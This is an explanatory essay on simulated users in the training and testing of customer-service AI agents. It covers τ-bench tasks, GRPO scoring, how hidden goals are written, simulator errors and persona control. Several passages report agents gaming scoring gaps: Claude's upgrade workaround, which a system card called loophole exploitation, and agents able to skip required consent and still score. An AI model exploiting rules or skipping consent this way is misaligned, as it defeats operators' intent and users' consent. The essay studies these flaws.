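# Simulated users in AI agent training and what they assume about people

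## How an agent is trained against a simulated user

A user simulator, or simulated user, is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI agent. Developers use simulators to test agents and, increasingly, to train them. During training, the agent has many conversations with the simulator, and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Many of these agents book flights, cancel orders and change records as well as answer questions, so they have to find out what the user wants, check whether the rules allow it and get consent before they act.

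*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) gives a short airline example. A customer named Mia Li asks to change her flight. The agent looks up her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket, which the airline never modifies but does cancel within 24 hours of booking. She booked about 21 hours ago, so the agent tells her that it can't change the ticket but could cancel it and book a new one, and asks whether she wants that. She tells it to cancel. The agent does, and the airline's records now list the reservation as cancelled.

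Mia Li is a fictional user. A user simulator writes her messages from a hidden instruction, which describes who she is and what she wants, and which the agent never sees. According to the instruction, she wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, will accept a cancellation and a new booking if a change is impossible, and is concise.

The agent is the language model that talks with the simulated user. It can read and change the database only through tools, which are small programs for looking up a customer or for booking, changing and cancelling flights. The database here holds 500 invented customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent also has the company rules, a document that sets out what the airline permits. The tools enforce some of these rules, for example by returning an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The agent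 has to apply other rules itself, such as how many bags a passenger has to pay for. When the conversation ends, a program gives it a number called the reward. In τ-bench the reward is 1 if the database ends up as it should and the agent has told the customer what she needed to know, and 0 otherwise.

### One step of training

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench to test agents, but the same parts can also be used to train them. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) are among those who have since done this, in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. Unlike testing, training uses the score to change the agent.

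A training step begins with a task. A program loads the database, gives the agent the company rules and gives the simulator its hidden instruction. The simulated customer opens with a request, and the two models take turns. Between messages to the customer, the agent can make tool calls, which don't reach the simulator. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), for instance, the software removes the raw tool results and the agent's private reasoning from the simulator's copy of the conversation. It also swaps the roles, so that the agent's messages appear where a chat model normally receives a user's. The simulator's only information about the agent's actions therefore comes from the agent's messages. If the agent writes that it has cancelled a ticket when it hasn't, nothing in the simulator's copy will contradict it.

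The conversation ends when the simulator produces a stop signal or the conversation reaches a length limit. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at five user messages and five replies, which covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. The timing of the stop signal can affect whether the agent succeeds, because a simulated customer who leaves early can make a competent agent fail, while one who never leaves gives a clumsy agent extra chances.

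The complete conversation, tool calls included, is a rollout. Once it has a reward, the training algorithm can update the agent. The algorithm in most of the work described here is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, with no user involved. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. It runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* has reward r_i, its advantage is

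A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Four rollouts of Mia Li's task might earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update makes the agent's words and tool calls in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed rollouts less likely. GRPO also discourages large changes in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

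With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the one success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A success gets a larger advantage when it is rare. If all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the agent learns nothing from the comparison. The useful tasks are therefore the ones on which the agent sometimes succeeds, and which tasks those are depends partly on the simulated user. If the simulated customer is so helpful that every attempt succeeds, or so unhelpful that every attempt fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to train on.

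*MIMESIS* (2026) trains only the agent during this stage and keeps the simulator frozen. The agent sees the customer's words and the tools' outputs as context, but the training objective excludes them, so the agent learns to respond to customers without learning to write like them.

Scoring a whole conversation with a single number is crude because every turn gets the same credit. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every User Says It All* that an agent is rewarded as much for repeating a failed search as for asking for a missing date in the same rollout. The obvious fix is to reward each turn separately, but Modecrua and colleagues found that naively designed turn rewards lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points.

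Chance also affects the comparison, because the simulator samples its words and each of the four attempts at a task is a different conversation. If the customer volunteers her booking number in one attempt and forgets it in another, GRPO attributes the whole difference in reward to the agent, including the part that came from the customer. Over many rollouts, these chance differences should mostly average out, but the simulator's consistent habits won't. If the simulated customer always volunteers her booking number, no rollout will reward the agent for asking.

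### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is whatever responds to the learner's actions. Yao and colleagues describe theirs as having two parts, the database and the user. The database is deterministic, so the same tool call on the same records always gives the same result. The user's replies are random, because the simulator can answer the same message in different ways.

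Suh and colleagues express this in the field's terms. Let o_t be the conversation up to the user's *t*-th message, and a_t the assistant's reply to it. The assistant next observes o_{t+1}, which is the same conversation with the reply and one new user message added. Whoever writes that message determines the probabilities P(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t). These probabilities are called the transition function, the rule by which the world moves from one state to the next. If the assistant has no tools, the user alone determines this function.

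A simulator's habits matter much more than the flaws of a single badly written test question, because the simulator is the only source of human behaviour in this stage of training and the rewards depend on what works with it. The agent's underlying model has already read an enormous amount of human writing, so it isn't ignorant of people, but it practises only with the simulator. Suh and colleagues observe that a role-playing simulator, meaning a general assistant model prompted to act as a user, tends to write predictable messages, which makes the transition function nearly deterministic. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An agent trained with a predictable simulator can become very good at a narrow set of conversations and have no practice outside it. The choice of simulator can also matter to the people who use the assistant afterwards. When Suh and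 colleagues changed only the simulator, people preferred some of the resulting assistants to others.

### Speaking, acting and judging

Mia Li's simulator only speaks. Bao and colleagues trained their agents on the retail part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where the simulated user also only speaks. They note that because this user has no tools, success reflects the agent's actions.

A simulator can also act on files or devices that it shares with the agent. In a support call about a broken internet connection, for example, the agent can inspect the provider's records, but only the customer can restart the router, so the simulator needs its own tools and a simulated router to use them on. The outcome then depends on both models. The agent might diagnose the fault correctly and still fail because the customer pressed the wrong button, or it might succeed because the customer ignored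 bad advice. The agent also has to get the customer to act correctly, and an error by the simulator can damage the files or device they share.

The simulator can also act as a judge, with its approval, or a score it assigns, becoming some or all of the reward. Many set-ups give this job to something else. τ-bench uses a program. Suh and colleagues use two other language models, each of which gives the finished conversation a whole-number score from 0 to 10, and average the scores. These judges receive a description of what the user actually wanted, which the assistant never sees, so they can mark down a reply that is pleasant but doesn't address it.

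In other designs, one language model both simulates the environment and calculates the reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes one such design, Simia-RL, which saves the developer from having to run any real system. On a set of office tasks called OfficeBench, agents trained in the simulated environment did better than agents trained in the real one, possibly because the simulated one was more consistent and easier to explore. However, that result concerns simulated software more than simulated people. And if the model has a mistaken picture of the world, the mistake affects both what happens in the rollout and how the rollout is scored, with no independent check.

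I would expect mistakes in judging to be the most damaging of all.

 A strange message from the customer gives the agent one odd conversation to learn from, whereas a wrong verdict changes what the training rewards.

### What the simulator stands in for

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. The principals in the airline conversation are the customer, who gives instructions in her messages, and the airline, which gives them in the company rules and says nothing during the conversation. The customer wants a change that the airline doesn't permit, so the agent has to know whose instructions take priority. Developers train for this directly. For example, the training data for the open model *K2-V2* (2025) include conversations that teach it to put system instructions ahead of user requests.

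The simulator models the customer as a principal only in a limited sense. It produces messages that a customer might send, and the agent has to gather what Yao and colleagues call "information and authorization" from them. When the simulated Mia Li tells the agent to cancel, the agent should treat this as permission. But no real person stands to lose a flight, and the simulator has no authority or interests beyond those in a paragraph that a developer wrote. A real customer might discover the next morning that she had misunderstood what she agreed to, and complain. The simulated customer stops existing when the rollout ends, so harm that would have surfaced later affects training only if the reward accounts for it.

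### From dialogue statistics to prompted models

Simulated users are older than large language models. They come from research on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for booking flights, where engineers wanted a program to learn when to ask a question and when to confirm an answer. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) traces the statistical approach to Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini, who in 1997 proposed predicting the user's next action from the system's last one, P(user action | system action). The actions were abstract moves like "provide the destination" rather than sentences.

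This model had no memory and no goal, so a simulated traveller could say she was flying from New York and then, when asked for her destination, name New York again. Levin and colleagues later allowed only sensible pairs of question and answer. Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal, written as a table of values such as film and showing time, and mapped the paths a conversation could take. Pietquin made each response depend on the goal and a simple memory of what the user had already said.

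In the training procedure that Schatzmann and colleagues describe, researchers first fitted a user model to recorded conversations between people and machines, then let the dialogue system learn by trial and error against it. Recordings alone weren't enough, because one system of the time had around 10^87 possible dialogue states, while the available collections held about a thousand annotated dialogues. Recordings also couldn't show how a user would have answered a question that the recorded system never asked.

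The survey criticized simulated users for keeping one goal from start to finish, and the criticism still applies. A real traveller may begin with a vague wish for a cheap Christmas flight, then settle the details or change her mind as she learns what is available.

Over the next decade, many researchers used agenda-based simulators, which keep the user's pending actions in a stack. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) combined such an agenda with a neural network that turned the chosen action into a sentence. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) used a neural network to choose the actions, based on the whole conversation so far. Hand-written rules could produce realistic behaviour, but *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2023) notes that developers had to rewrite them for every new domain.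 Prompted language models removed most of that work, because a developer can now describe Mia Li in a few sentences and get fluent messages back.

The statistical simulators of 2006 learned from records of real users. The role-playing simulator, which Suh and colleagues identify as the dominant type in assistant training, needs no human data. This is a large part of its appeal and also the reason to doubt it. Learned simulators, which train on what real users wrote, return to the earlier approach with much stronger models.

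### Why developers simulate, and who is known to do it

Suh and colleagues give three reasons for simulating users: it scales, it costs less than recruiting people, and it doesn't expose anyone to a half-trained model. The last reason matters more for agents that can spend money or delete records than for a chatbot. Scale is especially important for GRPO, which needs repeated attempts at the same task, because a customer couldn't keep repeating a conversation without being influenced by the earlier attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts at each mathematics question.

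Li and colleagues also describe OpenClaw-RL, a system that learns from live users instead of simulated ones. This avoids the question of whether a simulator resembles people, but it means that people use the agent while it is still learning.

Published experiments with simulated users vary in their tasks and models. Li and colleagues point to UserRL, a 2025 framework with practice environments for clarifying what a user wants, persuasion, travel planning and tool use. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model with roughly 120 billion, as the simulated user. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* used agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the user. All its reported runs used the version of that service available before an update on 31 July 2026. Relying on someone else's online service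 is a practical problem because its owner can change the training environment. The agents in these experiments are small by current standards, and results from them may not carry over to the largest models.

The laboratories' own practice is harder to establish. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on an on-device agent model, describes a pipeline for synthetic training data in which invented personas stand in for users. The pipeline links the personas in networks of relationships across email, messaging and calendars, and can shift the clock to represent tasks that last several days. For part of the K2-V2 data, gpt-oss-120b played both the user and the assistant while a smaller model played the tool. In both cases the simulated conversations served as examples for the model to imitate, not as part of the trial-and-error loop described above. The two reports show that developers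 use simulated users to produce training data, but not how much the leading laboratories rely on them in reinforcement learning, or what goals the simulated users are given in their hidden instructions.

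## How the simulated user's goal is written and success is checked

In τ-bench, the person who writes a customer's hidden instruction also writes the answer key for the conversation. The instruction and the key must match, because the program that scores the conversation accepts only the outcome in the key. Many of τ-bench's assumptions about customers follow from this.

### One retail task, from instruction to score

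Yao and colleagues print one of their retail tasks in full. The simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She should mention the two requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad today and very brief.

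The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't have both. A good agent finds her account from her name and zip code, then looks up the order and the cheapest pet bed and chair. It works out that the exchange would save her $41.64, while returning the bottle would refund its $54.04 price. The agent tells her both figures, and she picks the return. The rules also require the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes any record. It then makes the return, and the simulator sends its stop signal.

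The reward is a product of two parts, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key. Here the only change in the key is the return of that bottle, refunded to a particular credit card. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the $41.64, or rounds it to "about $42", earns 1 × 0 = 0. The agent can look things up in any order, because r_action depends only on changes to the records.

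This check is fast, and nobody has to judge whether a conversation went well. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break the shop's rules by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still get full marks. Mei Davis's debt and sadness aren't part of the score either.

### The rules in the simulator's prompt

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, includes the general prompt that accompanies each hidden instruction. Under this prompt, the simulator must follow its scenario strictly, write one message at a time, paraphrase the instruction and release information only as the agent asks for it. It must treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown and not make it up.

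The simulator can end the conversation by sending one of three markers, which mean that its goal is satisfied, that the agent has transferred it to someone else, or that the scenario doesn't give it enough information to continue. Suppose the agent asks whether the customer would take a voucher, and the scenario doesn't mention vouchers. A real customer would think about it and answer, but by its rules the simulator should treat the matter as unknown or end the conversation.

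In τ²-bench the hidden instruction has separate headings for the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what he doesn't know and how he should behave. One retail customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel one item, he wants to cancel the whole order, with the refund on a gift card. If a gift card is impossible, he doesn't want to cancel at all. He doesn't know whether the order has shipped, whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift-card refunds, or what his own email address is. He is missing only facts, and already knows what he wants for every answer the shop could give.

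### Who writes the goals

Ivan Hernandez is so decisive because the scoring requires it. If a hidden instruction doesn't name a payment method, the simulator may choose a credit card in one conversation and a gift card in the next, and the final databases will differ. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo against it, read the conversation and tightened the wording, repeating this until they were sure that only one outcome was possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never solved. This editing removes customers who would be happy with either card. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that using one particular agent to refine the instructions may have introduced a bias.

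Programs and language models can do some of the writing. For the telecom part of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of phone faults, such as a loose SIM card. A program combined these into 2,285 tasks, and the researchers used 114 of them. A simulated telecom customer's goal might be to get the phone's status bar to show a signal. Other developers have a language model draft whole tasks, which people then check.

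Developers who have logs of real conversations can also ask a language model to read each one and write down what the person wanted. This "intent" becomes the simulator's hidden instruction. The goals therefore come from real people, but the model infers them after reading the whole conversation. If a traveller settles on January only after seeing the Christmas prices, the inferred intent may be "book a flight in January", and the simulator will ask for January in its first message. The agent then never practises the part of the conversation in which the person made up their mind.

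All these methods tend to produce a customer who has one definite goal, knows it from the start, keeps it to the end and is satisfied exactly when the records match the key. Training on such customers rewards an agent for finding out what the customer already wants. A clarifying question helps because it always has a correct answer, and the agent can settle on an interpretation early because the goal won't change. The agent gets no reward for explaining a choice the customer hasn't thought about, because the customer has no choice left to make. Even in the Mei Davis task, where the agent has to lay out two options, the customer's instruction already contains the rule for choosing between them, and the agent only supplies the numbers.

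These assumptions fit many service calls, since someone who phones to cancel an order usually knows what they want. The shop's rules in τ²-bench even forbid the agent to give "subjective recommendations or comments", so an agent that gave its opinion on which of two lamps to choose would break them. The assumptions fit much less well when someone is planning a trip or choosing an insurance plan.

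Recent benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers bookings and similar services, still have the simulated customer speak from predefined task goals. Other benchmarks take a different approach. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) compares earlier benchmarks on several features and marks "goal clarity" as absent from UserBench, VitaBench and WildToolBench.

### Customers who change their minds

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tries to relax the assumption that customers keep their goals. Its 315 banking, retail and airline tasks each specify an ordered list of goals, which the agent doesn't see. The simulator moves through the list during the conversation, and may switch to the next goal after sending four messages on the current one, after the agent has done something helpful, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

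Rana and colleagues count the agent as having recovered from a shift in the customer's goal if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often carried on with the old plan for several turns. These are older models, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves. Acknowledging a goal is much easier than achieving it. On an overall score that combines correct actions, communication and compliance, Claude got 69.9% and GPT-4o 59.5% on the same tasks.

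These customers may not be changing their minds at all. In one banking task, a customer named Taylor Johnson asks the bank to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge. At the end, the customer wants both. This is a useful test of whether an agent can handle a second request, but handling a retraction is much harder. Rana and colleagues say the shifts follow a script and the customer often announces them. They leave gradual drift, conflicting goals and partial reversals for future work.

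Success would be harder to score if a customer really changed her mind. Suppose she asks for a different size, consents to the change, and then decides she wants the original after all. τ²-bench's retail rules let the agent change the items in a pending order only once, so it can't switch her order back. Whoever writes the answer key would have to decide whether the agent should have anticipated her doubts, and comparing databases can't resolve that. Fixed goals avoid this problem, but they also remove any reason for the agent to slow down when a customer sounds unsure.

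### Requests that the rules forbid

Some simulated customers ask for things that the company doesn't allow. When the agent should refuse, the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that explains the rule kindly, one that just says no, and one that never finds the booking all leave the records unchanged. All three earn full marks unless the answer key also lists information that the customer must receive. Since the customer may get nothing she wanted, a matching database is weak evidence that she was satisfied.

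The best-known dispute over such a task comes from *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's announcement of a model it released in November 2025. In the τ²-bench airline task, a distressed customer wants to postpone his flights by two days, but he has a basic economy booking, which the airline doesn't modify. Claude noticed another rule, which lets passengers on any reservation change cabin as long as the flights stay the same. It proposed upgrading him to a higher cabin first and then changing the flights, because the ban covers only basic economy. He would pay more but get the dates he needed. The program scored this as a failure because the expected answer was a refusal.

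In its announcement, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" but concedes that in other contexts a clever way around a restriction could count as reward hacking, meaning that a model satisfies the letter of a rule or objective in a way its writer didn't intend. Anthropic's system card, a longer technical document about the model, calls the behaviour "loophole exploitation" in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. According to that passage, the behaviour appeared without any instruction to look for workarounds and persisted across several versions of the model. It disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the company rules to say that they were meant to prevent every route to a modification.

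Both descriptions are defensible because they depend on what the airline wants. If it wants to sell upgrades, Claude served both the airline and the customer well. If it bans changes so that basic economy passengers can't get around the restriction, Claude served the customer at the airline's expense. The written rules don't specify which is true, so the task's writer, not an airline, chose the interpretation used in the answer key.

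Mia Li's agent also suggested a way around the ban on changing a basic economy ticket. It could get a full score because her hidden instruction already covered that suggestion.

Anthropic was describing a test, but in training the same answer key would shape the agent. Suppose three of four rollouts end in a refusal and one in the upgrade. Because the failure is the rare result, GRPO would push the agent hardest against the one conversation in which it found something the customer could use. This is good training if the airline meant to rule out every change. Otherwise, the agent learns to stop at the first rule that blocks a request. The score is the same in both cases, so a developer would have to read the conversations to find out which it was.

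### When the answer key is wrong

Claude's upgrade was a hard case, but other faults in the answer keys are plain mistakes. *SABER* (2025) audited both parts of τ-bench and found contradictory booking rules in the airline tasks and missing details in the retail ones. For instance, one customer wants to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. The audit led to a corrected task set, τ-Bench Verified.

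Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on the group's agent evaluation site, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in this widely used test. The group also offers a clean version with the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks have answer keys with the wrong passenger details, and some refer to dates that have already passed, so nobody could carry out the request. Others require the agent to cancel flights that the airline's rules forbid it to cancel.

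An error in the answer key mostly adds noise to a test and lowers the highest score an honest agent can reach. In training, if the key requires a cancellation that the company's rules forbid, the agent is rewarded for breaking those rules whenever its cancellation matches the key. GRPO treats this reward the same as one for a correct cancellation.

Sierra, which develops the benchmark, has added many corrections from outside users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks in the current version. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a page for developers who want to run the benchmark, describes this version as having 375 tasks, including some in a new banking domain. Scores on the 2024 airline tasks therefore shouldn't be compared with scores on the corrected ones, even though both appear under the name τ-bench.

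### Simulators that lose track of the goal

Even a flawless instruction helps only if the simulator follows it. Yao and colleagues compared four ways of running the simulator, including having it reason before writing and having a second model check its messages. They examined 50 failed airline conversations for each method and attributed only 2 to 4% of the failures to the simulator. The agent's success rate ranged from 30% to 41% across the methods, though some of that range is probably chance, since each method had only three runs of 50 tasks.

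Barres and colleagues found many more errors when two people reviewed each conversation between an agent and a customer, both played by GPT-4.1. They counted 47 simulator errors per 100 conversations in the airline domain, 40 in retail and 16 in telecom. Most were harmless, such as breaking the turn-taking rules. But 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones contained a critical error, which made it impossible for the agent to succeed. They credit the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and say.

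The two sets of figures differ partly because Yao and colleagues counted causes among failed conversations, while Barres and colleagues counted errors among all conversations. Yao and colleagues' agent also failed most airline tasks through its own mistakes. As agents improve, the simulator's share of the remaining failures grows. GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of the airline tasks, so if critical simulator errors caused 13% of all conversations to fail, they would account for roughly three in ten of its failures. They could account for most of a much better agent's failures.

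Some critical errors, if common in training, would teach agents bad habits such as skipping required questions. In one retail conversation, the agent asks the customer to confirm that she has listed every item she wants to change, as the shop's rules require. The simulated customer confirms and tells the agent to proceed, but the same message includes the stop signal. The conversation ends before the agent can make the change, and the reward is 0. An agent that had changed the order without asking could have earned 1, because consent doesn't affect the score.

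Simulators also invent facts. In the airline conversations, 15 of the 47 errors were references to something with no basis in the scenario. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who, according to his instructions, doesn't have his credit card details. When the agent needs them to proceed, the simulator makes some up.

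Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations in which small open models (7 and 8 billion parameters) played the user, and sorted the failures by type. The most common, at 33%, was confusion about the goal, such as asking to return two items when the instruction was to return one and exchange the other. Contradictions of the instruction, like the invented card, made up 23%. In another 21%, the simulator ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest, it ran out of turns before finishing its requests, or focused on one part of its goal and neglected the others.

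Mehri and colleagues then measured on a larger scale how often simulators fail to follow their instructions. A language model splits each hidden instruction into parts and updates the status of every part after each turn. A task counts as successful if the simulator at least attempted it, so the simulator isn't penalized for the agent's failures. The researchers report overall failure rates of 10 to 40% for open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

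Those averages combine very different results. On the τ-bench tasks, the simulators pursued their main objectives in 94% or more of cases, but kept to their rules of behaviour, such as being a private person who reveals little, in only 37 to 66%. The comparison is a little unfair, because a single slip counts as a permanent failure for a rule of behaviour. The automatic judge was also least reliable on these rules, agreeing with human annotators 73% of the time against 86% overall. Still, these simulators seem to be much better at pursuing the goal in the instruction than at behaving like the person it describes.

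Mehri and colleagues propose a repair in three stages. First, before each message, the simulator receives an updated list of what it has done and what remains, which raised average success by up to 5.4 percentage points. Second, they fine-tuned the two small models on 1,000 conversations produced with that list so that the models could keep track without it, which gained up to 11.0 points over the untrained models. Third, they trained the simulator with GRPO, rewarding it for staying close to its instruction, and the largest total gain reached 14.1 points.

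Even in these best cases, the gains were uneven. On the retail tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by only about one point overall, and its compliance with rules of behaviour fell slightly, from 40.8% to 38.2%. On a harder set of tasks that Mehri and colleagues built, the 8-billion-parameter model went from pursuing 86% of its objectives to nearly all of them, but its match with the person described in the instruction dropped from 74% to 59%.

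Better goal tracking is worth having if it stops a simulator from returning the wrong item, but it also enforces the assumption that people don't change their minds. Mehri and colleagues open with an example of a simulated customer who accepts a refund in store credit although his instruction rules it out. They treat this as an error to repair, and for scoring it is, but a real customer might have listened to the agent, weighed a quick credit against a slow refund and changed his mind. The repaired simulator will refuse the credit every time, so an agent that trains with it will learn that offering store credit wastes a turn.

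## How much the simulated user says and how patient it is

Two simulated customers with the same goal can give an agent very different amounts of work. Suppose each wants a table for two at 18:45 on Sunday, at a moderately priced restaurant in the centre of town. The first puts all of this in her opening message, so the agent can search and book straight away. The second opens with "I need a restaurant". When the agent asks for her preferred area and budget, she answers "somewhere central". The agent has to notice that she hasn't given a budget, then either ask again, guess or search without a price limit. The answer key is the same for both customers, but an agent that trains only with the first never practises asking for missing details or handling incomplete answers.

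### Setting disclosure and temper

A developer can control how much the simulated user reveals by adding a line to the simulator's prompt. τ²-bench, for example, tells the simulator to release information only as the agent asks for it. The user's temper usually comes from a persona, a short description like the one that made Mei Davis sad and terse.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives each simulated user a score between 0 and 1 for every personality trait, which the software expresses on five levels from very low to very high. Developers can add other traits, such as patience or skill with technology. For large tests, the software draws the scores from a normal distribution, then changes any score below 0 to 0 and any score above 1 to 1. If a developer who wants disagreeable users sets both the mean and the standard deviation of agreeableness to 0.2, about 16% of the draws fall below 0, and all of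 those users get the lowest possible score.

Developers can also script the behaviour. A separate program or model determines when the customer should lose her temper and rewrites her next message accordingly, so her impatience doesn't depend on the simulator following an earlier instruction. A similar rule can make the customer give up, for example once the agent has asked for the same thing twice. A turn limit is cruder because it cuts off every conversation at the same length, however well the agent behaves.

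Activation steering changes how patient the simulated user is without instructions in the prompt. The developer runs the model on patient and impatient versions of the same messages, records its activations (the numbers its layers pass on), and subtracts the patient average from the impatient one. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes should make its messages more impatient, with larger multiples having a stronger effect. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

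An agent's success can depend a good deal on how patient and clear the simulated user is. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a test for online-shop support agents, had GPT-4o serve simulated customers who were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. It succeeded in 58.3% of attempts with calm, patient, clear customers. Changing one trait at a time lowered the rate to 55.0% for angry customers, 48.1% for impatient ones and 45.0% for vague ones, so vagueness seems to have hurt the agent much more than anger did. Changing all three lowered it to 40.0%. The experiment used only 20 tasks, chosen because the persona strongly affected them, so the drops would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks.

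A simulator won't necessarily behave like the persona in its prompt. Mehri and colleagues found that simulators followed their rules of behaviour far less often than they pursued their goals. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 2,460 tasks and found that how a model talks doesn't predict whether it will act in character. Every model family had trouble with personas that had several attributes. A simulated customer can therefore complain about the delay in every message and still keep waiting indefinitely. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulations with human participants and suggests that people react more strongly to what they can observe of the AI.

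### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, isolated the effect of disclosure by splitting tasks that normally arrive in one message into "shards", which together contain the same information. In one school arithmetic problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate. With all these details, the answer is five hours, because he gains 12 snowballs an hour.

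GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw every shard and revealed at most one per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and putting it into natural words. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user ran out of shards. As a control, the assistant also received all the shards at once as a bulleted list. If it did well with the list but badly in conversation, the rewording done to create the shards couldn't explain the poor result.

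The experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for tasks including Python programming, database queries and arithmetic, with ten runs of each. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average. When the shards came one at a time, performance fell by 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, got 93.0% of the database queries right from the full instruction and 46.0% in conversation.

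Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's best runs (the 90th percentile) with its worst (the 10th). The best runs were only 16% worse than with full instructions, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, splitting a request into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

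This inconsistency is useful for GRPO, because the same model often succeeds in one attempt and fails in the next. But the simulated user determines what the agent learns from comparing those attempts. Laban and colleagues' user reveals a new shard in every message, whether or not the assistant has asked. An agent trained with it could do well by waiting to answer until the user stops adding facts, and would get less practice at asking for facts that a user won't mention unprompted.

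The average loss is slightly smaller in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a rerun by Laban's team in which the drop was 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extended the test to systems that look up documents before answering. These systems also became less accurate and reliable, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

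Researchers disagree about what would fix this. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. It proposes adding a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training models to behave in conversation as they already do when they receive the whole request at once. It tested five models on about 100 instructions per task and concludes that training can largely remove the loss from incomplete requests. If that result holds in larger tests, the second model may be unnecessary, and much of the problem is that models answer too soon.

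### Customers who digress, lose patience or send half a message

Laban and colleagues' user is slow to provide information but otherwise easy to deal with. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a more difficult one. They chose four behaviours based on marketing research about troublesome customers and logs of people talking to chatbots: asking for unavailable services, going off on tangents, losing patience and sending incomplete messages.

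The simulator starts with GPT-4.1-mini playing a cooperative customer. Other models then change the customer's goal or messages to produce each behaviour. A separate model, the state tracker, lists the facts in the goal and marks off those the customer has provided. If the customer tries to end the conversation before giving them all, the system adds the missing facts to the customer's message. An "ending verifier" stops the customer from leaving while the agent still has something to do, such as make a booking the customer has just approved. The researchers rerun any conversation in which a final check finds that a fact from the goal is missing.

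Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains, and on 157 tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task four times. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the final database matched the answer key, with MultiWOZ first and τ-bench second.

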